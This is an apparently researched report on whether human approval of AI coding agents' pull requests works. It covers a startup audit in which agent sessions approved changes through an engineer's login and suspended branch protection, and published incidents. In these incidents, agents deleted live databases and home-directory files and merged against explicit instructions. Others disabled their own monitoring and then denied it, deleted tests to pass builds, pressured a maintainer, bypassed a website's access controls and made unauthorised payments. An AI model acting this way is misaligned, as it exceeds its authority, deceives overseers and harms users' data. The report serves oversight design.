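Recent estimates of the share of agent pull requests merged without human review differ widely. In the public projects covered by *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, the share fell between mid-2025 and early 2026 from more than half towards the steady rate of about 14 per cent for pull requests written by humans. Yet *Autonomy*, Amplifying's index of agents' activity on public GitHub, found no human reviewer for 54.5 per cent of 268 merged agent pull requests from July and August 2026. It counted only repositories that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars.

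The mix of projects and agents accounts for some of the disagreement. For most agents, Amplifying sampled 120 pull requests from 120 different repositories, so a tiny project counted as much as a busy one. The share with a human reviewer varied greatly by agent and fell for each of these five when Amplifying included smaller personal repositories:

| Agent | Organisation-owned or at least 10 stars | All repositories |
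|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 79.5% | 66.7% |
| Cursor | 70.7% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | 44.4% | 31.7% |
| OpenAI Codex | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Devin | 32.0% | 13.3% |

A sample with many Copilot pull requests from established projects will therefore look much better reviewed than one with many Codex pull requests from personal projects. Amplifying still calls the index a preview, and some of these rates are based on few pull requests.

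Researchers also disagree about what counts as a review. *Are your dependencies code reviewed?* (2022) accepts any of four kinds of evidence, including a formal review on GitHub or a merge by an account other than the one that opened the pull request. Suppose Copilot opens a pull request to fix the delivery rule, and the developer who asked for the fix reads it and merges it without submitting a formal review. This study would count the change as reviewed because a different account merged it, but a study that looked only for formal reviews would not.

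The developer who gave the agent the task is especially hard to classify as author or reviewer, because they did not write the code but did ask for it and may want it finished. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* reports that 40.1 per cent of agent pull requests were examined only by that developer, while 21.5 per cent of human pull requests were examined by no one but their author. Agents' changes look better reviewed than people's if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and worse reviewed if the developer counts as the author.

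The stricter definition is more useful to an organisation that wants a second person to check the code, but the looser one is enough if it only wants someone to have read it. Meeting either definition doesn't show how carefully the person read the code.

Comments and merge times suggest that reviewers scrutinize agents' work less than people's, but how much less is uncertain. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, agent pull requests merged faster than human ones and attracted less discussion, both in total and per line changed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* compared 2,275 merged pull requests of each kind in Python projects and found that most differences in review and integration were small. The agents' changes were also about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, so lighter review may sometimes have been reasonable.

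Busy companies may be moving in the opposite direction from the public projects. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites March 2026 data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3 per cent as teams went from low to high AI adoption. If that means their share rose, a team that had merged 20 per cent of its pull requests without review would now merge about 26 per cent that way. Osmani's explanation is that reviewers could not keep up with the volume of code. The data don't show that this was the cause, but He and colleagues also found that human review became less common as volume grew at the firm they studied.

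### Why reviewers miss faults

Several habits can lead a careful reviewer to approve code without properly checking it. The first in *Looks Fine to Me* was automation bias, the tendency to defer to an automated system instead of seeking independent evidence. One participant ran the test cases and the compulsory check and assumed the code was correct when both passed, even though the researchers had warned that the check was basic. Others asked the agent to handle unusual cases or write the tests. That can help, but only if the reviewer knows what the tests cover, because an agent that omits refunds from the code may well omit them from the tests too.

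Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, which were the ones that made the check fail. This suggests a risk in adding more automated tests. They catch more faults, but reviewers who see more tests pass may also conclude that there is nothing left to look for. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a tool could show which requirements no test covers, though they did not try this.

Vigilance, or sustained attention to a repetitive task, also declines. It declined in Anthropic's testers within a single session, and it may decline in reviewers over months. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* cites work by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more agent pull requests and commented less over time. Reviewers can put less effort into each change even as the share of pull requests with no review falls, because a project may require an approval on every change.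 If the agent was improving, the reviewers may also have had good reason to relax.

Dissanayake and colleagues trace this problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation", which pointed out that automating routine work leaves people to supervise the automation but takes away the practice they need to step in when it fails. A developer who no longer writes payment code, for example, may gradually become worse at reviewing it.

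Faults are also rare, which makes close reading feel pointless. Suppose one change in 20 is faulty, and a careful reviewer spends 15 minutes on each change and finds 40 per cent of the faults. The reviewer then finds one fault for every 50 changes, or every 12.5 hours of reading. If the agent improves until only one change in 200 is faulty, the reviewer finds one every 125 hours. Almost every quick approval turns out to be harmless, so the reviewer comes to believe that skimming works.

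*Looks Fine to Me* provides an early hint that even one success can make reviewers less careful. When a silent defect came immediately after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 tasks. When the agent completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in only one of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, and overall, participants were no better at catching silent defects after an obvious failure than before one (40 and 39 per cent). The researchers therefore treat the result as suggestive. If it is right, a reviewer who has just seen an agent fail will be careful for only a change or two, and most faults will arrive after that care has faded.

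Feedback may help for longer. Participants fixed 28 per cent of the silent defects in the first round of three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 51 per cent in the second round. Their checks were better aimed, though no more frequent. Practice may explain some of the improvement, and one participant who had failed a task began to suspect a trap in the questions.

A team could try the same thing by occasionally planting a known fault in a change it will not merge, then telling the reviewer whether they caught it. The team would also learn what share of planted faults its reviewers catch, though they would spend some hours reading changes that nobody needs.

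## Whether a recorded approval shows that a person decided

A company that requires a person to approve each change usually wants to be able to prove later that a person did. The normal proof is the approval recorded on the pull request. Coding agents weaken that proof because an agent logged in as a developer can submit an approval that looks identical to the developer's own.

Suppose a developer at the online shop has an agent correct the delivery rule and open a pull request from the developer's account. A colleague's agent reads the diff, sees that the tests have passed, and approves the change through the colleague's account. GitHub stores the account, the review's state ("approved"), the time, and the exact version of the code that the approval covers. It would store the same four facts if the colleague had spent half an hour reviewing the change, or had glanced at the agent's summary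 and told it to approve.

| Question | What GitHub records | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | Account, state and time | Whether a person or an agent decided |
| Which version did they approve? | Revision | Which lines anyone read |
| Did the tests pass first? | Revision tested, start, finish and result | Which tests the check contained at the time |
| Who merged it? | Account and time | Who gave the instruction |

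### The audit at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* measures how often agents approved changes in this way at Bashi AI, a London startup whose software analyses borrowers' confidential financial documents for credit funds. Its author, Adam Manji, is the startup's technical lead. Prospective clients had asked how the startup protected those documents, so it was preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In such an audit, an outside auditor examines a company's security controls.

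The engineering team was Manji and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions at once. Some wrote code, one reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and another did the merges. All the sessions used Manji's GitHub login, which also had permission to change the branch protection rules. No agent had its own GitHub account.

Manji examined all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026, of which 657 (84 per cent) showed signs of agent involvement. Manji identified the approvals and merges made by agents by searching about 2,240 saved session files for approve and merge commands and matching these with GitHub's records. One of the 30 matches checked by hand was wrong. The surviving files went back only to 14 September, because Claude Code deletes them after about 30 days, but that was still two weeks before the team started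 working under its approval rule on 28 September.

Under that rule, a change could enter main only if an account other than the author's had approved it and a required automated check had passed. Manji tested every merge against three conditions:

time of approval < time of merge

time the check passed < time of merge

revision approved = revision checked = revision merged

The last condition matters because an agent may add a commit after a reviewer has approved the change, in which case the approved code differs from what enters main. Manji also ignored approvals that GitHub had dismissed. For the check, Manji used the latest run that had started before the merge, so that an earlier pass would not count if a later run failed.

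GitHub enforced the rule without interruption from 3 October. In the next two weeks, the team merged 263 pull requests into main, excluding those from a bot that updates third-party packages, and all of them met the conditions. In the setup period, when administrators could merge without approval, only 103 of 391 merges met them.

Of the 263 merges, 192 had an approval from an engineer's account. According to the session files, the other 71 (27 per cent) had only approvals that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of these, the change also carried an agent's marker. For those 57, GitHub showed one colleague approving another's work, although one agent had worked on the change and another had submitted the approval.

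Manji had set up the agents to work this way. Some of the approvals passed on Manji's decision, while for others Manji told an agent to review the change critically and decide. Manji kept no record of which were which, so the audit does not prove that any particular one of the 71 lacked a human decision. It also does not prove that people made the other 192 decisions unaided, since Manji had no session files from the engineers' machines and one engineer reported using agents to draft reviews.

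Researchers who count human reviews on public GitHub face the same problem. If they treat every approval from a person's account as human, they will overcount wherever developers let agents use their logins.

The 27 per cent figure comes from two weeks at one firm with three engineers, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is elsewhere. Manji also managed the team being studied, chose which incidents to record, and used Claude to help analyse the data. Client confidentiality prevents the firm from releasing the session files, so outsiders cannot repeat the matching. But the gap in the records does not depend on the sample, because any team that shares people's logins with agents will have approvals that could have come from either a person or an agent.

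### Merges outside the rule's reach

The rule worked only where GitHub enforced it. Between 28 September and 2 October, agent sessions suspended the protection for individual merges, mostly under an emergency exception that the firm had recorded while dealing with a security problem. Eighteen of the 59 merges in those five days failed Manji's test. Of these, 14 were approved after merging and four were never approved. Four of the 18 also lacked a passing check, because the script that merged them had read the wrong status and recorded a pass.

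Protection also covered only main and the production branch. On 14 October, an agent merged seven related pull requests into side branches in 58 seconds. It merged six of them before their checks had started, using approvals given to earlier revisions. This did not break the firm's rule, and the combined change received a new approval and passed a check before it entered main. But it changed 1,325 lines across 56 files. The engineer had approved the parts separately, and GitHub's records do not show whether the engineer then read them as a whole.

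A team can look for gaps like these by running Manji's test on its own records. The test needed only about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub for all 786 pull requests, so a team could run it every week. The team would find merges that bypassed the rule, but not those an agent approved through a person's account, because those merges pass the test.

### When the engineers thought review mattered

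Manji asked the two engineers how they reviewed agents' changes. One usually read a good part of the diff, but not every line. That engineer's review agents read the diff, ran the tests and drafted the review, and the engineer then checked their findings and decided whether to approve. The other rated the statement "I've read and understood every changed line" at 4 out of 5.

Both said that review mattered when they tested a claim against something outside the proposed change. One had run a new test five times, and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automated check. The other had tried boundary values, which in the delivery example would mean placing an order of exactly 50 euros instead of only reading the new comparison.

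Reviews added little when they only confirmed what the automated checks had already shown. This fits the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants often missed a fault because they had not checked the relevant risk. The engineers' answers are much weaker evidence, since only two engineers were asked and their manager was the one asking.

Their account also shows that dismissing approvals when the code changes ties each approval to the right revision, but adds approvals that involve no new judgement. Between 28 September and 16 October, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals because someone had changed the code after the approval. In 29 of those cases, the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main. One engineer described approving an unchanged diff again as "close to zero effort".

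An approval can also record a decision that differs from the one the reviewer made. One engineer approved two pull requests on the condition that somebody first fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub counted both as ordinary approvals, and both pull requests were merged without the fix. The engineer could have prevented this by requesting changes and approving only after the fix was made.

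### Written instructions and server permissions

On 19 August, Manji started an agent to do research, with explicit instructions to report back and take no action. It merged two pull requests and opened a third. Manji usually responded to such mistakes by writing a standing rule for agents to read in later sessions. Of 45 such corrections between 21 September and 8 October, only 3 had a technical mechanism to enforce them, 7 had partial enforcement, and 35 existed only as text. An AI model helped with this classification, and nobody checked it independently. *Who Approved This?* does not report how often agents broke the rules that existed only as text.

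In *Only the Human Merges*, Grazier (2026), a solo developer, describes building an app called Whelk with agents. After 108 days, the agents had co-authored 1,551 of its 2,364 commits. Grazier wrote a rule that agents must never merge, but on 24 September an agent merged a change despite the rule. Four days later, Grazier set the server's permissions to reject any agent's request to merge. No agent merged in the seven weeks between then and Grazier's post.

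Grazier also had a rule against writing comments in the code, but left it as a written instruction. Agents added about 1,200 comments in seven weeks. Grazier thinks written rules fail because an agent can usually find a good reason for an exception in the case at hand. That is plausible, but this is one project with a single recorded breach of the no-merge rule, so it cannot show how often agents would have merged without the permission.

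Even a small failure rate adds up when agents work quickly. If an agent breaks a written rule with probability *q* each time it has the chance, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one breach in *n* chances is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*

If *q* is one in 1,000 and there are 50 chances a day, a team has a 63 per cent chance of at least one breach within 20 working days. A server permission avoids this risk as long as the agent cannot change the permission.

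Bashi AI had not met that condition, because the login its agents used could turn off branch protection. Exemptions can also undermine a rule. GitHub's *New ruleset bypass type* (2025) announced that administrators could exempt chosen apps, teams or roles from all of a repository's enforced rules. An exemption skips the rules silently, whereas an ordinary bypass leaves a prominent trace in the audit records. A company that relies on the human merge step therefore needs to control who can edit the rules and who is exempt from them.

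Some approval features do not stop an agent from acting without approval. GitHub lets agents suggest changes to issues, such as a new label, for a person to approve, but describes these approvals as "a workflow convenience, not a security control" (GitHub, 2026). An agent with permission to change issues can apply the change directly.

### Tying an approval to a person

Manji's main proposal is to give agents their own GitHub identities and reserve the credentials that can approve changes for people. Separate identities are not enough, because any GitHub account that can open pull requests can also review them, so the approval rule must count only approvals from named people. A team can list those people in a code-owners file, which records who is responsible for each part of the code, and require approval from one of them. Agents can still comment on changes and merge them after approval,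 but only people should be able to change the protection settings.

At the online shop, the colleague's agent could then post its findings under its own name, and GitHub would block the merge until the colleague approved. This works only if the agent cannot access the colleague's credentials. An agent running on the colleague's computer might be able to use a saved password or a logged-in browser.

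Giving the agent and the developer separate identities can also let the developer approve a change they requested. If the agent is the author of the pull request, a rule that excludes only the author doesn't exclude the developer. A team that wants a second person to review the change has to exclude the requester too. *Who Approved This?* also recommends a GitHub setting that requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

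Proving that a person decided would take little time. From 28 September to 16 October, agents submitted 86 approvals through Manji's account, fewer than six per working day. Manji could have pressed the button for each in a few minutes a day, but reading the changes would have taken much longer. A personal login shows that someone accepted the change, but that person may have approved it as carelessly as most of Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands.

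Bashi AI has not yet tested most of these remedies. Its agents were still using Manji's login three days after the study ended. The maintainer of athanor, another project on GitHub, found the same problem and gave the project's agent a separate identity in October 2026.

### GitHub's rules for its own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent already has a separate identity. According to GitHub, its commits list Copilot as the author and the person who started the task as co-author. The commits are digitally signed, which shows that they came from the agent and that nobody has altered them since. Each commit message links to the session log. An auditor can therefore find out who requested a change and what the agent did, neither of which Bashi AI's GitHub records showed reliably.

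GitHub does not count the approval of the person who asked Copilot for a pull request, so in any repository that requires an approval, someone else must give it. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* adds that the repository's branch protections and required checks still apply. These rules do not stop the approver from letting another agent make the decision.

Before coding agents became common, GitHub introduced a setting that stops GitHub Actions, its automation service, from approving pull requests (GitHub, 2022). Without it, a developer could have an automated script approve a change that no other person had reviewed. GitHub left automated approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing workflows, so administrators had to turn them off.

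Since September 2026, GitHub administrators have also been able to let Copilot's approval count. An enterprise can block the option everywhere or leave the choice to its organisations, which can leave it to each repository. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it does a person's. The record shows that Copilot approved the change, so a team that accepts AI approval this way is at least open about it, whereas Bashi AI's records did not indicate AI approval.

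Administrators still need to configure this option carefully. GitHub explains that Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, so a pull request can change the instructions for its own review. Administrators can reduce this risk by excluding the instruction files from the paths that Copilot may approve. GitHub (2026) also extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests from bots, including its own cloud agent, so administrators should check whether Copilot's approval would count for changes that Copilot wrote before they turn on approvals.

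Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, a check in public beta, lets a team set how many people must approve changes to each part of the code. It reads that policy from the default branch, so a pull request cannot loosen the policy that applies to it. But under some settings, a change can merge when nobody except its author has looked at it.

### Who answers for a change

Under CC8.1, the SOC 2 criterion for managing changes, companies are expected to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way, but they do not need to have two people review each one. Bashi AI chose approval by a second account as its evidence. An agent's approval would therefore not necessarily break the standard, but the company would mislead an auditor if it presented the approval as the technical lead's own judgement.

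Manji expects an auditor to examine the changes that reached production, and 43 of the 71 had by the end of the study. The firm plans to disclose the agent-submitted approvals in the system description it gives the auditor. Manji also proposes keeping a record that a person with authority took responsibility for each decision, in a form that agents cannot write. No auditor has yet judged whether that would be enough.

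Open-source security guidance is stricter. *Who Approved This?* notes that a draft standard in SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation for protecting software from tampering, calls for two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch. On a plain reading, one person and an agent would not satisfy it. Bashi AI could not show that its 71 merges met the standard, because it does not know whether a second person agreed to them.

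Other organisations make people responsible without specifying what evidence they must leave. The UK's Ministry of Justice tells its developers that Copilot's reviews do not replace human review or responsibility for code quality. Wang and colleagues give the Claude Code team's principle as "You land it, you own it", where landing a change means merging it.

An ownership rule determines who has to explain and repair a fault, even if the owner never read the change. Manji is answerable for the 71 merges regardless of who decided on them. A company can name an owner without delaying the change, but if it wants a second person to look for faults, it needs to say what an approval means. At Bashi AI, one engineer's approval meant that they had checked the agents' findings and accepted the change, which is less than an auditor might assume from the word "approved".

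## Which kinds of damage a human merge step can stop

Even a reviewer who reads every line can stop only the damage that arrives through a merge. A coding agent can also do harm before it opens a pull request, or without ever opening one, by running a command that deletes data or by changing a live system directly.

| How the harm happens | Is a human merge step in the way? | Other controls |
|---|---|---|
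| Faulty or insecure code enters through a merge | Yes | Automated tests and security scans |
| A command deletes or exposes data while the agent is working | No | Isolation, limited credentials, permission prompts, backups |
| The agent changes settings or infrastructure outside the repository | Only if such changes have to go through the repository | Limited credentials, approval for production access |
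| Code quality declines over many merges | Yes, but the reviewer sees one change at a time | Searches for duplicated code, planned clean-ups |

### Faulty and insecure code

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes a security fault in Microsoft's data-formulator project. Copilot added code that put a table name supplied by the user straight into a database query. An attacker could have used the name to add commands to the query, a weakness called SQL injection. The fault stayed in the repository for several weeks before the maintainer removed it, and the researchers mention no attack. A human merge step gives someone the chance to catch a fault like this, if they read the query and recognise the danger.

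The researchers examined 302,579 commits marked as coming from one of five AI tools, in 6,299 public repositories. They ran code-scanning tools on the files before and after each commit to count the problems it introduced. Between 7.5 and 14.8 per cent of commits introduced at least one, depending on the AI tool. Most of these problems were code smells. About 1.7 per cent of all commits introduced a possible security problem, and 0.5 per cent introduced an error such as using an undefined variable. AI commits introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed.

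Scanning tools found every problem in this count, so a team could have blocked most of them without a human reviewer. The count leaves out faults that only a person would notice, such as a discount that goes to the wrong customers. It also includes false alarms, about one in seven in a sample the researchers checked by hand. The researchers scanned every branch, so some of the commits may never have been merged.

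Liu and colleagues did not examine human-written commits for comparison. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 pairs of functions, each with one human version and one that an AI model generated from the same description. The AI versions had more security findings, and more severe ones, in Python and Java, but fewer high-severity findings in C.

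Nobody had reviewed or merged the generated functions, so these results describe what might reach a reviewer, not what a reviewer would merge. Evidence on merged code is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that agents' merged changes needed specific repairs more often than people's, while *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that they were no more likely than people's to introduce bugs.

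Human review is especially useful when a change weakens the automated checks, because a test cannot catch its own removal. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that some agents get a failing build to pass by deleting tests or skipping checks. It tells reviewers to block such changes unless they are explicitly justified. It also advises them to trace the most important path through the code from input to output, looking for problems such as a missing permission check on an untested path.

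Reviewers need to read the diff itself, because an agent's summary can be wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports two cases in which agents weakened safety monitoring during routine coding work. In one, the agent then falsely told the user that it had not. An agent can also pressure the person who decides whether to merge, as a model did to a software project's maintainer in a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute.

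### A merge that a person stopped

A human reviewer at Anthropic stopped the incident-response agent from getting another agent to push a fix. Clinton does not say that the fix was faulty. If it was sound, automated tests would probably have passed it, since they check what code does and not whether the agent that requested it had the authority to, whereas a person can ask where a change came from. Anthropic could also have prevented the request by restricting which agents could contact each other.

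The case shows that the step can work, but not how often. Clinton also estimates that Anthropic's current automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs that got past earlier checks and caused incidents on claude.ai, the company's chat service. The estimate does not show how many of the rest a careful human reviewer would have found.

### Amazon's outages and the reported sign-off rule

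Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March 2026. One locked shoppers out of checkout, prices and account information for six hours, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* cites reports that another outage, on 2 March, caused about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders.

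Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about AI's role. Roytburg reports that the newspaper saw an internal document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and a later version that left this out. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

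If Amazon is right, a suggest-only rule would not have prevented the incident, because the AI only gave advice and a person acted on it. The rule might have made no difference even if the Financial Times was right about AI-assisted changes, since neither account describes an agent merging its own work. Amazon also says its systems let the engineer's mistake affect more than it should have. Releasing a change to a few customers first would limit such damage whether a person or an agent made the mistake.

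Amazon reportedly planned to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *'Proceed with caution'*), but it denies having introduced such a requirement. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems, during which engineers had to get two reviews before deploying a change. Amazon's denial and the NDTV report could both be accurate, because the reset as described depends on which system a change affects, not on whether AI helped write it.

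A second reviewer helps most when the two reviewers miss different faults. If each catches 40 per cent of faults independently, together they catch 1 − 0.6², or 64 per cent. But if both check the change against the same outdated wiki, the second may catch almost nothing that the first missed.

### Commands that delete or expose data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, an online platform for writing and hosting software. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and, according to SaaStr, told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes.

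The agent then told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered it manually. The known damage was therefore disruption and recovery work, not permanent data loss. Without a working backup, the same command could have destroyed the records for good.

A suggest-only rule for code would not have prevented the deletion, because the deletion did not depend on a merge. The agent could reach the live data because the development version of the app used the same database as the live one. Replit responded by automatically separating the development and live databases and restricting the agent to the development database by default. It also improved its tools for restoring data and announced a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

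A merge review can protect data if the destructive step is part of the proposed code. For example, an agent might write a migration (a script that changes a database's structure) with a line that deletes a table. If the script runs only after the merge, the reviewer can remove that line first. But the review comes too late if the agent has already run the script on the live database while testing it.

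Agents have also deleted files from developers' own computers. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* records a report by the investor Matt Shumer, who was using OpenAI's Codex for a cleanup task. A second agent, meant to review the work, got a folder's location wrong and deleted most of the files in his home directory before he stopped it. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux, quoted by Willison (2026), said there had been a handful of such deletions, most often when Codex had full access to the computer without a sandbox or automatic review. A merge reviewer could not have protected Shumer's files because they were outside any pull request, but a sandbox that blocked access to the home directory could have.

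Ordinary requests can lead to this kind of damage, as in two examples from Anthropic's internal incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Another user asked an agent to cancel a job on a shared computing cluster. The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else.

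Commands can also expose data without deleting anything. In another case from the log, an agent tried to share a script for debugging by posting it to an outside service, though the user might have considered the script confidential. Another agent hit a login error and began searching the computer for other access tokens, which might have been meant for a different task. Anthropic publishes these cases as examples of what auto mode is designed to block, and gives no cost for them. A suggest-only rule would not have prevented any of them, because none required a merge. A permission prompt could have, but only if the user read it more carefully than most of Anthropic's testers did.

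In two June cases that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026, its models did damage outside the company's own code. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that one model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data, and that another made an unauthorised payment with a cryptocurrency wallet its testers had not given it. Rejecting the models' finished work would not have undone the download or the payment. In response to the hospital case and others, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation.

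### Settings and infrastructure outside the repository

In December 2025, Cost Explorer, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) tool that shows customers their spending, went down in one region. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the infrastructure the system ran on.

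Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or manual action. The Stack reports that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected. Amazon describes the disruption as extremely limited and says no customer contacted it about the interruption.

Both explanations can be true. The agent may have chosen a bad action, and the permissions allowed that action to affect a live system. If Kiro changed the environment directly, as the reports suggest, a rule that covered only merges would not have prevented the damage. Amazon later required peer review for production access, which adds a human check before the action.

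Teams can extend the merge step to infrastructure by describing their servers and settings in files in the repository, a practice called infrastructure as code. An automated system applies the files after each merge. If the online shop worked this way, an agent would have to propose an edit to the file to replace the checkout server, and a reviewer could ask what would happen to orders during the switch. This protects the shop only if the agent lacks credentials to change the server directly.

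The rules that protect the main branch are settings outside the code. At Bashi AI, agents suspended branch protection for individual merges, and the human merge step did not prevent this. OpenAI disclosed a more serious case, which it marked as critical. Forlini reports that a model assigned to look up public data went on to access and change live systems. Looking up data should not require a merge, so a rule about merges would not have prevented this.

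### Slow decline in code quality

Some damage consists of many small changes that cause no trouble individually. Suppose an agent adding a gift-card page to the online shop writes a new function to calculate tax, although the shop already has one. Both give the right answer, so the tests pass. When the tax rate changes, a developer may update only one.

The risk grows with every copy. If a developer has a 10 per cent chance of overlooking each copy, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of updating all *k* copies is 0.9^*k*, which is 81 per cent for two copies and 35 per cent for ten.

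Huang, Jaisri and colleagues (2026), in *More Code, Less Reuse*, measured how often agents write code that resembles what a project already has. They used an AI model to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what the code does. For each pull request, they compared every new function *f* with every existing function *g* and kept the highest similarity:

redundancy score = max over *f* and *g* of cos(**v**(*f*), **v**(*g*))

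Here **v** is a function's embedding, and the cosine is close to 1 when two functions are very similar. The researchers used another tool to exclude functions that a developer had merely moved or renamed. The average score was 0.2867 for agents' pull requests, nearly 1.9 times the average of 0.1532 for people's.

Each score reflects only the closest match in a pull request, so the scores do not mean that 29 per cent of the agents' code was duplicated. All 617 pull requests in this comparison came from one project, crewAI. Huang and colleagues also do not explain how they scored pull requests that added no functions. If they scored these as zero, agents could have scored higher partly because they added new functions more often. The result is a good reason to look for duplicates in agents' work, but poor evidence that agents in general duplicate almost twice as much code.

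Huang and colleagues also used an AI model to classify the emotions in review comments across a wider set of Python projects. Comments on agents' pull requests showed less anger and disgust than comments on people's, and were more often neutral, joyful or sad. The researchers suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant. That is possible, but a reviewer can politely ask for a duplicate to be removed, and the researchers did not check whether reviewers had noticed the duplicates.

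GitHub's guide overstates this paper's findings. It states that agents' code introduces more technical debt (shortcuts that make later work harder) per change, and that reviewers feel better about approving it. The paper measured code similarity in one project and the tone of reviewers' comments, not total debt or how reviewers felt about approving. The guide's advice to search for an existing equivalent whenever an agent adds a helper function is still sensible, because if the duplicate stays, other agents may copy it again.

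In the commits that Liu and colleagues studied, AI tools fixed slightly more code smells (439,817) than they introduced (432,748). But 22.7 per cent of all the problems they introduced were still present in the latest version of the code. For example, a Devin commit from December 2024 made a web request without a time limit, so the program could wait forever if the other server failed to respond. The problem was still there when the researchers checked in 2026, though they report no outage from it.

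Either a human merge step or a scanning tool could have stopped that commit. Duplicated logic is harder to catch because the diff shows only the new copy, so the reviewer has to know or search the rest of the code. A team can also remove duplicates after the merge, for instance by having an agent search the whole repository for them every month. The delay does little harm while both copies work, though each additional copy adds to the clean-up.

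### Why published incidents cannot give a rate

Replit's deletion, the AWS interruption and OpenAI's disclosures show that agents can cause serious damage without a merge. They do not show that this kind of damage is more common than faulty merged code. Calculating a rate requires knowing how often agents caused harm and how often they could have. Published incidents include only some of the harm and leave out the merges and commands that caused none.

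Outage counts alone can't show whether agent changes are safer with human approval, because they leave out how many changes were merged. Suppose that news reports over a year cover 30 outages from agent changes that people approved and ten from changes that agents merged alone. If people approved 300,000 changes and agents merged 20,000 alone, the outage rate was one in 10,000 for approved changes and one in 2,000 for the others. Even those rates would not isolate the effect of approval, because teams might let agents merge only the safest changes.

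The count of incidents also depends on when it is made and how good the company's records are. OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases by mid-October 2026. Most were from May or June, and it discovered or disclosed those months later. The four newest cases all happened in June, but OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September. A count made in July would have missed those three, and a company with poorer records might never have found them.

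Vaughan (2026) summarises a dataset of 3,607 reported agent incidents, of which 17.2 per cent involved destructive actions and 6.6 per cent unauthorised access. These are shares of reported incidents, not of all agent tasks. People are also more likely to report a deleted database than a duplicated tax function.

Near misses are also absent from the public record, which makes human review look worse than it is. When a reviewer spots a dangerous line and asks the agent to remove it, there is no outage to report, whereas an outage caused by a line the reviewer missed may make the news. The review that stopped Anthropic's incident-response agent is known only because Clinton chose to write about it.

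Even a company that looks for near misses may find few. For its tests of auto mode, Anthropic had only 52 real examples of agents going beyond what users had authorised, because someone had to notice and label each one. It also tested auto mode on 10,000 ordinary actions, but it collected the two samples separately, so they can't be used to calculate how often agents exceed their authority.

Companies may also keep the necessary data private. Amazon told The Register that it had seen no compelling evidence that incidents are more common with AI tools. Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages* reports that the company provided no data that would let outsiders check this.

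A team can estimate its own rate of serious faults by counting the merges where nothing went wrong. If none of *n* similar changes causes a serious fault, the true rate is probably below 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence and assuming faults occur independently. After 3,000 uneventful merges, the team could rule out a rate much above one in 1,000, provided it had looked for faults and would have noticed them.

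## When a human approval is worth its cost

A human approval is worth having if the harm it prevents costs more than the approval does. For a single change, let:

- *p* be the chance that the change is harmful even though it has passed the automated checks
- *d* be the chance that the reviewer stops the change if it is harmful
- *H* be the cost if a harmful change gets through
- *c* be the cost of the reviewer's time
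- *w* be the cost of waiting for the reviewer

Without a reviewer, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. A reviewer removes a share *d* of it, so approval pays when

*p* × *d* × *H* > *c* + *w*

Dividing both sides by *p* × *H* gives the detection rate at which approval breaks even:

*d* = (*c* + *w*) / (*p* × *H*)

If the result is above 1, approval cannot pay, because even a perfect reviewer would cost more than the harm.

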